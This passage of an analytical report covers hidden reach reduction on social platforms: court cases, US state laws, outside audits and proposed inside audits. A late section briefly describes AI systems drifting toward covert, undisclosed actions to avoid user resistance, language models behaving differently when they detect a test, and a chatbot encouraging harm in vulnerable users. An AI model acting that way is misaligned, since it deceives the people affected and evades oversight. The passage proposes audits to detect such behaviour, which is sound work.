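| Account-security data | Disclose: Mekić already knew most of it |
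| Technical data | Disclose: X gave only general objections |
| Names of employees | Withhold: they are other people's personal data, and he didn't want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Withhold: they could show bot operators how fast the systems react, so the date is enough |

The appeal was in the data case, not the small claim, and concerned Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to their data. The finding that X broke Article 17 therefore still rests on a district court ruling, and another Dutch court could in principle interpret Article 17 differently.

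The appeal ruling is nevertheless the best test so far of the claim that disclosure endangers a platform's defences. The court examined the records and accepted only one of X's security arguments, the one about response times. This fits Leerssen's suspicion that platforms exaggerate the risk, though he isn't a neutral observer. He, Irion and Metikos wrote an expert opinion for the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*, in which they considered it unlikely that the information was a trade secret and thought the danger of evasion limited. The court also looked at only one man's file, and spammers who could compare thousands of such files might learn much more about the filters.

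Mekić's success is weak evidence of an ordinary user's chances, because he has legal training, his followers happened to notice the delisting, and he kept going for two and a half years. Delisting is also the easiest kind of reduction to prove, since anyone can type a name into the search box. Leerssen warns that someone who suspects subtler demotion in a recommendation feed may be unable to meet the burden of proof.

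The Dutch consumer and market regulator declined in March 2025 to take enforcement action against X, partly because his civil case was already under way. Members of parliament later asked about this decision and about the appeal. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), replied that a company can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances and that X had to comply immediately, but that enforcing a civil judgment is up to the parties.

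### Penalties as automated decisions

Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, sued Meta over undisclosed restrictions on his visibility and won without relying on the Digital Services Act, which did not yet apply when the restrictions began. A lower court had decided that Belgian courts lacked jurisdiction, but the court of appeal in Ghent disagreed. While the case was pending, the appeal court ordered Meta to lift the shadow ban or pay €1,000 an hour, according to the legal database IRIS Merlin. Its final judgment of 3 June 2024, Hof van beroep Gent (2024), awarded him about €27,000.

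The court relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person. When such a decision is lawful, the person can generally demand human review and meaningful information about its logic. In a February 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right to this information by holding that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). If the company believes this would expose a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The Amsterdam appeal court did much the same with the Guano notes.

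The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, took the view in its Guidelines 3/2025, adopted in September 2025, that the output of a recommender system may count as an automated decision. This could matter for measures that Article 17 doesn't cover, because Article 22 doesn't depend on whether a platform was enforcing its rules or merely ranking posts. But the decision has to affect the person significantly, and ranking one post low probably doesn't. It is also unclear how much the Board's view helps people who post, since a recommendation is primarily a decision about what to show a reader.

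None of these rights helps people who don't suspect anything, because a company only has to hand over the data when someone asks for it. Article 17, by contrast, requires the platform to notify users without being asked.

### Texas, Florida and Moody v. NetChoice

In the United States, the main attempts to regulate reduction were laws that two Republican-led states passed in 2021. Both go further than Article 17 in one respect, because they limit what platforms may do to a post as well as what they may leave undisclosed.

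Texas law forbids the largest platforms to "censor" people because of their viewpoint, and its definition of censoring includes "de-boosting" a post or denying it equal visibility. But platforms have to notify the author, give a reason and allow an appeal only when they remove content. If one of them demoted a Texan's post for its politics, it would violate the law but would not have to tell the author.

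Florida law requires platforms to notify users of shadow bans in writing within seven days, with a thorough explanation. A user who proves a violation can claim up to $100,000. The law also bars platforms from shadow banning posts by or about political candidates.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Trial courts blocked the laws' main provisions before they could take effect. The appeals courts then disagreed with each other. One held that Florida's limits on moderation were probably unconstitutional. It also held that the state's requirement to explain individual decisions was probably unconstitutional, because it was burdensome and exposed platforms to the risk of enormous damages. The other upheld the Texas law, including its notice requirement.

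The Supreme Court set aside both appeal judgments in *Moody v. NetChoice* on 1 July 2024. Because NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, the lower courts should have considered everything the laws might cover, including direct messages and online marketplaces, and compared the unconstitutional applications with the rest. They had looked mainly at feeds such as Facebook's. The justices sent the cases back without deciding whether either law was valid, and the trial courts' injunctions remained in place.

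The majority wrote that a platform which selects and orders other people's posts in a feed according to its own standards is engaged in expression, much like a newspaper editor, and that a state can't interfere just to balance the mix of opinions. It left open how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no content standards of its own.

When a platform demotes a post after judging it against its rules, Article 17 of the European law therefore requires it to give the author an explanation, whereas under *Moody* the same judgment gives the platform's ranking its strongest American constitutional protection. That protection doesn't rule out a duty of notice, since American courts accept laws that require businesses to disclose facts more readily than laws that dictate what they publish. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to ask whether the explanation requirements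 would unduly burden the platforms' expression. A short automatic message about each demotion would have a better chance under that test than the thorough written rationale that Florida required.

No federal law requires platforms to tell American authors about a demotion. Those who find out anyway usually have no case, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) shields platforms from most lawsuits over moderation decisions. X labels some restricted posts for both American and European users, but an American whose restricted post has no label can't go to court, as Mekić did, to demand the reason for the restriction.

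## Testing for hidden reduction from outside the platform

Authors, researchers and journalists can look for evidence of a penalty even when a platform won't explain what happened to a post. They can see how many views the post got, but not its counterfactual reach, which is the reach it would have had without a penalty. A post with 300 views may have been held down from 1,000 by a penalty, or people may just have found it dull. Anyone testing a platform from outside has to estimate the counterfactual reach, and some ways of doing so require much stronger assumptions than others.

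Users who suspect a shadow ban already test for one informally. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that in Nicholas's survey, 44% had diagnosed one from a drop in engagement and 42% had checked their visibility from a second account. A second account gives clear answers, but only about a few kinds of reduction. Falling views could result from any kind of reduction, or from an ordinary drop in interest.

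### Checking whether an account appears where it should

Delisting is easy to test because a search for an account's exact name should find any account that hasn't been delisted, however unpopular its posts are.

Erwan Le Merrer, Benoît Morgan and Gilles Trédan, computer scientists in France, ran tests of this kind on Twitter in April 2020 for *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*. They adapted the tests from shadowban.eu, a website where people could check their own accounts, and automated them on 86 machines. Their program looked for three restrictions:

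1. **Suggestion ban:** Twitter never suggests the account while somebody is searching.
2. **Search ban:** Twitter leaves the account out of search results, even for its exact name.
3. **Ghost ban:** Twitter replaces the user's tweets in a thread with a message that they are unavailable.

The researchers counted an account as shadow banned if it had at least one of these restrictions. They tested more than 2.5 million profiles, starting from four sets of accounts and adding the people those accounts had interacted with, then those people's contacts. The share of shadow banned profiles was 2.34% among those reached from randomly chosen accounts, 1.97% from known bots, 0.74% from celebrities and 0.50% from members of the French parliament.

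The one-in-40 figure isn't an estimate for all of Twitter. The randomly chosen accounts were created before late 2015, because Twitter's later account numbers were too sparse to sample, and the researchers had to discard about 93% of them for lack of recent interactions.

A positive result is strong evidence, since anyone can repeat the search and see that the account is missing. Passing all three tests is much weaker evidence that an account's reach hasn't been reduced, because its tweets may still have been downranked, and no public page shows where they would otherwise have appeared in people's feeds.

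*Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023) tested about 25,000 US accounts several times in 2020 and 2021. It found that shadow bans were relatively rare, and that accounts behaving like bots were more likely to have one and verified accounts less likely. An earlier write-up, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), covered about 41,000 accounts and found that 6.2% had been restricted at least once. This is higher than 2.34% partly because the audit ran six rounds of tests and included a fourth restriction, which hides replies behind a "show more replies" button.

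After allowing for incivility, bot-like behaviour and network size, Jaidka and colleagues found little evidence that Twitter restricted right-wing accounts more often. They needed these controls because an evenly enforced rule against abusive tweets would still affect one political side more if that side were ruder. Their result for incivility is unclear, because they write that uncivil accounts were more likely to have a ban, but their table shows that these accounts had a significantly lower chance of search bans and ghost bans.

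Such audits can also go out of date quickly. Jaidka, Churina and colleagues report in *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM triggered bans in 2020 but not in 2021.

### Were Twitter's restrictions random faults?

Twitter had blamed bugs when accounts went missing from search. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan turned this explanation into a testable hypothesis that a bug affects every user with the same probability, 2.34%, regardless of whom they talk to.

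If restrictions were spread at random, a network of 703 connected users would contain about 16 restricted accounts. The researchers found one such network with about 319, which has a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁵ under that assumption. Across the random sample, the contacts of a restricted user had a 9.3% chance of also being restricted, nearly four times the average.

The researchers then tried an epidemic model. It restricts 1.5% of users at random, and each of them then has a 9.55% chance of passing the restriction to each contact. The model produces about as many restrictions as the bug hypothesis, but in clusters, and it matched the observed networks much better.

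Spammers often interact with other spammers, so a filter that judged each account separately could still produce clusters of accounts with reduced reach. The clusters therefore don't show that Twitter limited accounts because of who they interacted with.

The study is strong evidence against a random fault, but many software faults aren't random. In 2018 Twitter said that groups of users had been boosting each other's presence through coordinated engagement, according to Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018). Twitter believed that these users' interactions with politicians' accounts, combined with the way its search suggestions worked, had made the politicians' accounts disappear. A fault like that would affect connected users together, so we can't tell from clustering whether the restrictions of 2020 came from a policy, a spam filter or a bug like this.

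### Posting test material on Instagram

A direct test can show that a platform is hiding an account, but not what triggered the hiding. To find the trigger, testers can publish posts that differ in only one respect and see whether the platform treats them differently.

After the Israel–Hamas war began in October 2023, hundreds of users accused Instagram of hiding posts that supported Palestinians. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), journalists created 70 accounts, along with two new hashtags so that other people's posts wouldn't interfere. Instagram doesn't show every post on a hashtag's page, so they first tested how often everyday photos, such as pictures of pets and plants, appeared there. Over three weeks, 148 of 152 appeared on the page for #markuptest at least once.

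Nineteen of the accounts then posted photos of tanks, soldiers, guns and bombed buildings. None of the photos showed casualties, blood or people in distress. After two rounds of testing, 20 of 29 war photos (69%) had never appeared on the page, compared with 14 of 172 other posts (8%). War photos were therefore hidden about 8.5 times as often. Instagram didn't notify any of the accounts.

Differences between accounts can't explain the gap, because the same accounts posted both kinds of picture. In the first week, only 6 of their 19 war photos appeared, compared with 36 of their 38 other posts.

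Another of the experiments shows why testers need a comparison group. Twenty accounts posted comments that looked like spam or bullying. Two days later, only 24 of their 37 photos (65%) were visible on the hashtag's page, whereas all but one of their photos had been visible before the comments. Visibility had also fallen, to 54 of 77 photos (70%), for accounts that had posted no such comments. Without that comparison, the drop would have looked like a punishment. The journalists never found out why the page had shrunk, and by the end of the experiment 55 of the 57 photos from the spam and bullying accounts had appeared.

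Eight of the ten spam comments remained visible to the accounts that wrote them but to no other logged-in user. The twit bit of the 1980s worked the same way.

To test for political bias, The Markup had about ten accounts follow and repost Israeli sources and about ten follow and repost Palestinian ones. The accounts posted photos of peaceful demonstrations tagged #istandwithisrael or #freepalestine. All the everyday photos they posted afterwards appeared on the test page at some point, with no significant difference between the two groups.

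This is only weak evidence that Instagram treated real users equally. The accounts were new, while the users who complained had posting histories that Instagram could penalize them for. The war photos came almost entirely from the Israeli military, so the test couldn't compare pictures taken by the two sides.

Instagram's rules could also differ by region. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta normally hid posts that its systems rated as 80% certain to be hostile speech, but had lowered the threshold to 40% for parts of the Middle East. Testers would have to post the same material from inside and outside the region to detect the effects of such a policy.

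The Markup didn't calculate statistical significance because its observations weren't independent. Testers used the same devices and internet connections for several accounts, so Instagram may have linked them. They also reused war photos in the second round, so one misclassified picture of a tank could have produced two failures. But the Dutch current affairs programme Nieuwsuur later replicated the results with its own experiments, according to The Markup (2025), which makes a fluke less likely.

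The gap is large enough that something about the war photos probably caused it. Instagram says it doesn't recommend content that may depict violence, and a classifier with a low threshold for violence could easily flag a photo of a tank. Meta declined to say why the photos were less visible, though it denied deliberately suppressing any particular voice.

### Comparing topics over time and feeds with each other

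Researchers who can't run an experiment can sometimes compare what happened to posts on different topics after a sudden change. On 22 January 2026 a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business, and users soon accused the platform of suppressing videos about immigration raids, Jeffrey Epstein and a fatal shooting in Minneapolis. TikTok blamed a data centre outage.

For Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics counted public posts containing political keywords and compared them with posts containing "recipe" and "oscar". If TikTok had censored politics, the number of political posts should have fallen further than the others. Posts on all the topics dropped to almost zero on 25 January, when the outage began. Views also plummeted for both kinds of topic and then started to recover.

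The comparison assumes that recipes and politics would have followed similar paths without censorship. That is reasonable when looking for a sudden collapse, but the comparison is less useful for detecting smaller changes. TikTok could have hidden a few hundred posts without visibly affecting the totals. It could also have demoted anti-Trump videos and promoted pro-Trump ones, leaving the total for "trump" unchanged. Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reported that Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics, said subtle changes to the recommendation system were nearly impossible to detect with the data TikTok provides.

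Researchers have used Twitter's chronological feed to estimate the reach posts would have had without ranking, since it shows what the same reader would otherwise have seen. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compared the chronological and ranked feeds around the 2022 US midterm elections and found that the algorithm showed people fewer external links. Low-quality sites made up a larger share of those links than in the chronological feed, at least for accounts with left-leaning or neutral networks.

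A chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because it can't show what would have happened to posts by strangers, and because a platform can apply a penalty in that feed too, as X's enforcement options allow.

The comparison also can't separate a penalty from everything else that ranking does. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found that right-leaning accounts got more exposure in Twitter's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. They concluded that the likely reason was the accounts' behaviour rather than their politics, because these accounts posted more agitating content and got more attention from Elon Musk. An audit that recorded only the accounts' politics might have mistaken the difference for a political preference in the algorithm. Whether the feed was neutral is still debatable, since attention from the platform's owner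 is a questionable reason to give an account more exposure.

### Views per follower on X

Twitter introduced view counts in 2022, which allowed outsiders to look for downranking directly in the number of people a tweet reached. But a celebrity's least popular tweet may get more views than a stranger's best one. In a study published at the 2026 NDSS security conference, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing The Secret Power*, therefore divided views by the size of the author's following:

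P-score = views ÷ number of followers

They used two public datasets, one of over 17 million tweets about military aid to Ukraine, from November 2022 to March 2023, and one of about 35 million tweets about the 2024 US presidential election. To compare types of content, they excluded replies, retweets, quotes and tweets without usable view counts, which left 1.8 million and 7.2 million tweets respectively. The table gives the median P-score for each type.

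| What the tweet contained | Ukraine war | US election |
|---|---|---|
| No link | 0.246 | 0.056 |
| A link to another social platform | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| A link to other Twitter content | 0.097 | 0.029 |
| A link to an unclassified website | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| A link to a news outlet | 0.033 | 0.012 |

At the Ukraine medians, an author with 10,000 followers would get about 2,460 views for a tweet without a link and 330 for one linking to a news story. The median P-score for tweets without links was about eight times as high as for tweets linking to external websites in the Ukraine data, and four times as high in the election data. Tweets linking to other social platforms did better than those linking to news, which counts against the idea that Twitter was mainly protecting itself from rivals.

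Galeazzi and colleagues found no systematic ideological bias among users. They inferred people's views from the prominent accounts they retweeted or replied to. The median P-score was 0.118 for ordinary supporters of military aid and 0.136 for opponents, while it was 0.049 for Trump's supporters and 0.048 for his opponents. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reliability of the linked source made no consistent difference either, so if Twitter was penalising links, it penalised those to reliable and unreliable sources alike.

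Some individual accounts did differ sharply. The Russian state outlet RT's median P-score was about a twelfth of the Kyiv Independent's, and Donald Trump's was about four times Kamala Harris's. Galeazzi and colleagues consider it likely that Twitter reduced RT's visibility. But the EU's ban on RT was already in force and may have cut some of the outlet's followers off from its posts.

The evidence about Trump and Harris is weaker. Galeazzi and colleagues point out that people who saw Trump's tweets were less likely to retweet them, yet the tweets got more views per follower. They suggest the algorithm may have favoured him. The same pattern could also appear if his tweets travelled far beyond his supporters, to people who were curious but wouldn't share them.

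The P-score is based on the assumption that views rise in proportion to followers, which may be wrong. For accounts posting about Trump on TikTok, Ibrahim and Girmay found that views rose with followers to the power of 0.73. An account with ten times the followers would get only 5.4 times the views, so its views per follower would be about half as high. If the same were true on X, accounts that post links would have to be hundreds or thousands of times larger than other accounts to explain the gap. But among TikTok accounts posting about Israel and Palestine, views barely depended on followers. In that case, accounts with eight times as many followers would have an eighth of the P-score even without any penalty.

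Galeazzi and colleagues compared prominent accounts within groups of similar size, but their main comparison of tweets with and without links pools tweets by different authors. Comparing the two kinds of tweets within each author's account would be a better test, because the author's follower count would be nearly the same for both.

### A suppression gap that disappeared on TikTok

In their July 2026 audit, Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok was suppressing one side of three political disputes: immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. Every hour from 3 to 28 April, they recorded the views of videos by 67 accounts they had chosen to represent the two sides. They collected 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos.

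When the hourly observations were pooled, as an analyst with a large dataset might do, accounts critical of Trump and accounts supporting Palestinians seemed to get significantly fewer views per follower than accounts on the opposing side. The probability of such a gap arising by chance was apparently below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When the data were reduced to one value per account, there was no significant gap on any of the topics.

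The pooled analysis treated repeated measurements of the same thing as if they were independent, a mistake called pseudoreplication. A video with 50,000 views at noon will have about 50,000 views at one o'clock, so the second measurement adds almost no information.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent observations a dataset is worth. If *N* is the total number of observations, *m* the number from each account, and *ρ* the correlation between observations of the same account, then

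effective sample size = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose an audit follows 40 accounts and records 1,000 observations of each, with a correlation of 0.5. The total is 40,000, but for comparing one group of accounts with another,

effective sample size = 40,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.5) = 40,000 ÷ 500.5 ≈ 80

The audit has about as much information as 80 independent observations. An analyst who treated all 40,000 as independent would underestimate the margin of error by a factor of about 22 (the square root of 500.5). A gap that seemed to be 11 standard errors from zero, which is almost impossible by chance, would be only about half a standard error, which often happens by chance.

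Recording the same accounts more often barely helps. Ten observations of each of the 40 accounts would be worth about 73 independent observations, and further observations of those accounts could never raise that above 80. Observing 80 accounts ten times each would be worth about 145, with a fiftieth of the data.

The correlation in the TikTok data was much higher, at 0.98 between observations of the same video. The 940 videos on the chosen topics had about 184 hourly observations each, so the 173,050 rows contained about as much information as 960 independent videos. Even 960 overstates the sample size for comparing political sides, because each side consisted of only a few accounts. There were 17 accounts for Trump and 14 against him, and 13 for Israel and 12 for the Palestinians.

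Ibrahim and Girmay checked this with a simulation. They randomly reassigned the accounts to the two sides 3,000 times, which removed any real effect of politics. A sound test should then show a significant gap in about 5% of runs. The account-level test did so in 4% of runs and the pooled test in 95%.

Other comparisons have the same weakness. In an April 2026 article, Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab compared engagement on the 200 most recent tweets from each of 18 publishers on X. Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026) reported her comparison under the headline that X punishes accounts that post links. Owen's sample contained up to 3,600 tweets but came from only 18 publishers, three of which were news aggregators rather than news organisations.

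The TikTok comparison also suffered from confounding, which occurs when the groups differ in something else that affects the result. Ibrahim and Girmay found three such differences between the accounts supporting Israel and those supporting the Palestinians:

- **Audience size:** The typical pro-Palestinian account had about 274,000 followers and the typical pro-Israel account 75,000. If a video from each got 30,000 views, the first would have 109 views per thousand followers and the second 400, so the larger account would look suppressed.
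- **Age of the videos:** The audit typically first recorded pro-Israel videos 128 hours after they were posted, but pro-Palestinian ones within an hour, before they had had time to collect views.
- **Language:** The pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts hardly ever did, so their potential audiences were different.

A larger dataset wouldn't remove any of these differences. Ibrahim and Girmay still found no significant gap in reach between the accounts on the two sides when they looked only at videos in English. They also found none after adjusting for followers and the age of the videos.

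The audit had too few accounts to detect a modest difference in how TikTok treats the two sides, so it doesn't show that TikTok treats them equally. The results for Trump and for Israel and Palestine are compatible with accounts on one side outperforming accounts on the other in nearly three out of four random pairings. Ibrahim and Girmay say they can rule out moderate-to-large suppression, but many people would consider a difference of that size at least moderate. The audit's main test also compared accounts with each other, so it couldn't detect TikTok demoting only some of an account's videos.

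Ibrahim and Girmay did find a significant difference in how people reacted. Videos critical of Trump or supporting Palestinians got more likes, shares and saves per view, which they think is a sign of a more engaged audience. They acknowledge that this difference doesn't rule out suppression. If TikTok stopped recommending a video to strangers, most of the remaining viewers would be followers, who are probably more likely to react.

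### Cause and intent

A platform can reduce a post's reach through a deliberate rule, a classifier's mistake, a software fault or an ordinary prediction that people won't be interested. Outside tests can rule out some of these causes, but they can rarely narrow them down to one.

| Method | What a positive result can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | The platform was hiding the account when someone checked | Whether a rule, a spam filter or a fault was responsible |
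| Controlled posting | Something about the test material made it less visible | Whether staff wanted this or a classifier made a mistake |
| Comparison over time | One topic lost more views than others after a change | Whether something else affected that topic at the same time |
| Comparison of feeds | Ranking changed what the same readers saw | Whether it applied a penalty or predicted low engagement |
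| Comparison of view counts | One group got fewer views than another | Whether the platform or the audience caused the gap |

Links on X are a good example because outsiders have measured the gap and the company has talked about it. Galeazzi and colleagues admit that they can't prove what caused the low P-scores without access to the algorithm, but they think a penalty is much more likely than a lack of interest. Axios' *Musk says X discourages links in posts* (October 2023) reported that X's owner had acknowledged that the platform discouraged links. Two years later, Çıtak's *X's new iOS experiment changes how external links open* (2025) reported an explanation from X that made the lower reach sound less deliberate. When someone tapped a link, the page filled the screen, and creators had complained that posts with links got less reach under this layout. Readers are presumably less likely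 to use a post's buttons when they can't see them.

In July 2026, someone asked Musk whether X still penalised tweets with links, and he replied, "We haven't for over a year." PPC Land's *X drops year-old link penalty, Musk tells Zuckerberg on platform* (2026) notes that the code X released that January had no rule against links. But the ranking model didn't count clicks on external links as engagement. People who leave to read an article don't stay to like or reply, so the model could learn to rank such posts lower even without a rule.

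If Musk's answer means that X did penalise links until about the middle of 2025, the penalty would cover both of Galeazzi and colleagues' datasets. But their P-scores, and the view counts of any publisher who complained, would look the same if the model had simply learned to predict less engagement for posts with links. The best evidence that X meant to discourage links is Musk's own statement.

Outside tests provide stronger evidence of intent when the effect is too selective to be a by-product of ranking. In 2023, readers of The Markup timed how long links on Twitter took to open. The Markup's *Twitter Is Throttling Patreon Links, Creators Say It Undermines Their Livelihood* (2023) confirmed that links to the crowdfunding site Patreon and to WhatsApp, and at times Meta's Messenger, took an average of 2.5 seconds longer. Ranking determines which posts people see, so it wouldn't explain a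 delay after someone clicks a link. Someone at the company therefore probably chose which sites to delay, though the timings couldn't show who or why.

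## What an audit with inside access should check

It is hard to tell from view counts whether X penalised posts with links until 2025, but an auditor with access to its ranking system could find out fairly quickly. If X kept the records, the auditor could take a few thousand old posts with links, compare each post's score before and after every adjustment, and see whether a penalty or the model's own prediction had pushed it down the feed.

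A full inside audit would need a log of every penalty, a random sample of posts that were not penalized, a breakdown of the readers each group of authors failed to reach, and a test of whether the system is more likely to select measures that nobody will hear about. Part of the log already exists in the EU, and EU law gives auditors and researchers some of the access they would need for the rest. The other three checks are proposals.

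### A log of every penalty

Large platforms already keep some record of penalties, as Danny Mekić found when he asked X for his entries in its internal system, Guano. The nearest public equivalent is the EU's Transparency Database, which lacks several details an auditor would want.

| What the log should record | What the EU database has |
|---|---|
| Target (the post or account) | Nothing that identifies it |
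| Rule | A category, often a very broad one |
| Size (the score before and after the penalty) | Nothing |
| Start and end | Fields for both dates |
| Readers affected, if the penalty varies by reader | Nothing |
| Notice (when the author got a message) | No separate record, though each entry should copy a message to the author |

Trujillo and colleagues point out that researchers can't match an entry to a particular post or user. Researchers can count a platform's demotions but can't check whether any of the demoted posts lost readers. Some entries also arrive late. In the second half of 2025, TikTok filed nothing on 36 days, and its median delay was 17.6 days.

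An auditor should check independently that the platform's log is complete. They could draw a random sample of posts from the ranking system's own records, pick out those whose scores fell after the first calculation, and look for each one in the log. If 1% of penalties were missing from the log, a sample of 300 penalised posts would have a 95% chance of including at least one post missing from the log (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

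This check would miss a classifier's verdict that the platform feeds into the ranking model, because there would be no earlier score to compare. The log would therefore also need to record each verdict the model used, so that the auditor could rerun the model without it.

### Sparing some posts at random

A log can show that a penalty halved a post's score, but not how many readers the post lost. To measure that, the platform could randomly exempt a small share of the posts it flags and compare their views with those of the posts it penalises. Suppose exempt posts average 1,200 views and penalised ones 300:

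loss of reach = 1 − 300 ÷ 1,200 = 75%

Flagged posts are exempted at random, so the exempt and penalised groups should be alike in everything except the penalty. X's published figure of 81% came from comparing labelled posts with healthy ones, so other differences between the posts could have affected it.

The platform would have to exempt many posts, because a few posts get most of the views. Suppose the standard deviation of views among exempt posts is 6,000. With 2,000 exempt posts, the 95% margin of error on their average is about 263 views, which puts the loss of reach between roughly 68% and 79%. With only 200, the margin is about 832 views, and the loss could be anywhere from 19% to 85%.

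The auditor should also be the one to choose the exempt posts at random, since staff might pick the mildest ones. The 75% would apply to a single post that the platform spares while still penalising nearly all the others. If the platform dropped the penalty altogether, flagged posts would compete with each other for places in the feed, and the average post would probably gain fewer than 900 views.

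The obvious objection is that the platform would be showing people posts it believes are harmful. In this example, 2,000 exempt posts would get 1.8 million extra views in total. Neither the readers nor anyone lied about in the posts has agreed to take part.

On the other hand, a platform that never tests its penalties is also experimenting on people, but without learning from it. If its classifier is wrong about 30% of flagged posts, 600 of the 2,000 posts exempted from the penalty are harmless, and their authors regain readers they should never have lost. The Nextdoor trials are a partial precedent, since they left half the participants without a filter. But those trials tested new filters, and removing a protection people already have may be harder to defend, even if they end up seeing the same posts.

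Random exemptions seem acceptable for clickbait, dubious health tips and most borderline insults, if there is an ethics committee and a rule for stopping early. They aren't acceptable for threats, sexual material involving children, or posts that encourage suicide. For some demoted posts that are too risky to exempt, an auditor could compare posts just above and just below the classifier's threshold, as the Facebook study of deleted comments did. This doesn't show anyone posts they wouldn't otherwise have seen, but it measures the penalty only for posts near the threshold.

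Another harmless method is to rank each feed twice, once with the penalty and once without, and show readers only the penalised version. The auditor could then count the feeds in which the post would have appeared without the penalty. This count would miss everyone who might have seen the post because an earlier reader shared it, so it would underestimate the lost reach of posts that spread widely. Capping the views of exempt posts has the same weakness.

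### Which readers an author failed to reach

A platform can apply its rules evenly and still change what people believe. In a simulation by Chen and Zaman, shadow bans affected both political sides but moved opinion in one direction. They also cite earlier research in which limiting visibility equally for everyone unintentionally increased polarization. An auditor therefore has to check outcomes even when the rules are neutral and are followed.

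Suppose a platform penalises the same number of left-wing and right-wing authors, and each side loses 100,000 views:

| Authors | Views lost among their own supporters | Views lost among undecided readers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Right-wing | 90,000 | 10,000 |

Among undecided readers, who are presumably the easiest to persuade, left-wing posts lost nine times as many views as right-wing posts. An audit that counted only penalties or total views lost would miss this difference, because those totals are the same for both sides. Random exemptions would let an auditor fill in such a table by comparing the audiences of exempt and penalised posts for each group of readers.

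The table doesn't prove bias. Perhaps without the penalty the left-wing posts would have had 120,000 views from undecided readers and the right-wing posts only about 13,300, so that both lost 75%. An auditor should report both the percentage of views lost, which shows whether the platform treated the two sides alike, and the number, which shows how much readers missed. People will disagree about whether a platform has to correct a lopsided result that an even-handed rule produced, and they need both figures to argue about it.

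### Testing for a preference for concealment

If optimizing systems drift towards covert influence because people resist what they notice, an auditor should be able to detect it. The auditor would give a system the same decision twice, keep the effect of each option fixed, and change only which option the post's author will hear about.

Suppose a trained model can either exclude a post from search or keep it out of recommendations, and the auditor sets up the test so that both options cut reach by 60%. In one run, the author gets a message only if the post is excluded from search, and in the other, only if it is kept out of recommendations. If disclosure doesn't affect its choice, the model should choose the same option both times.

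Suppose the auditor tries this with 1,000 posts, and the model changes its choice for 300 of them. If those changes were noise, about 150 would favour the silent option, and a count outside 133 to 167 would be unusual. If the model picked the silent option in both runs for 270 posts and the disclosed one for only 30, it would clearly be biased towards the silent option.

The auditor would then need to find out why. They could check whether complaints, appeals or closed accounts count against an action in the system's objective, set those penalties to zero, and repeat the test. If the preference disappears, the system was avoiding resistance. If it doesn't, the system may have copied human moderators who rarely sent messages, or learned that notifying users helps spammers. Repeating the test with only established, well-behaved accounts would help rule out spam as the reason.

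This test wouldn't work on many ranking systems, because their input doesn't show whether the author will get a message. The auditor would instead have to examine how the company chooses between versions of a penalty, starting with its records of past experiments in which only one version notified authors. The auditor could also ask the decision-makers to choose between two penalties, using invented results that show the same effect on reach but different numbers of appeals. People and advanced language models may choose differently when they detect a test, so the records of real decisions are probably better evidence.

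Averages can hide all of this. In the experiment with simulated users by Williams, Carroll and their colleagues, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour mostly in the 2% of users who welcomed it. If a moderation system acted silently in 60% of its decisions about a vulnerable 2% of authors and in 1% of its decisions about everybody else, the overall rate would be only 2.2%. A random sample of 1,000 authors would include about 20 of the vulnerable ones, so the auditor should sample more of the authors who are least likely to complain, such as newcomers and people who have never appealed. Testing a hundred subgroups at the usual 5% significance level will produce about five false alarms, so the auditor should confirm any finding with new data.

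EU law already requires one check on subgroups. The largest platforms must publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 in their reports for late 2025, and that X covered seven. An overall accuracy figure can also hide many errors. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but 52% recall, so its systems missed nearly half of what they should have caught. Accuracy can be almost perfect even then because most posts break no rule.

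### Audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*) requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, including the Article 17 duty to explain demotions.

On paper, auditors have nearly all the access they would need for the checks above. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), they should be able to request personal data, inspect algorithmic systems and use testing environments, with the platform's staff available to operate them. The platform may not influence the auditors' methods, but it supplies the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditors base their criteria on those. If a platform's benchmark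 is that it sends a message for every demotion in its log, an auditor could pass it without checking whether the log is complete.

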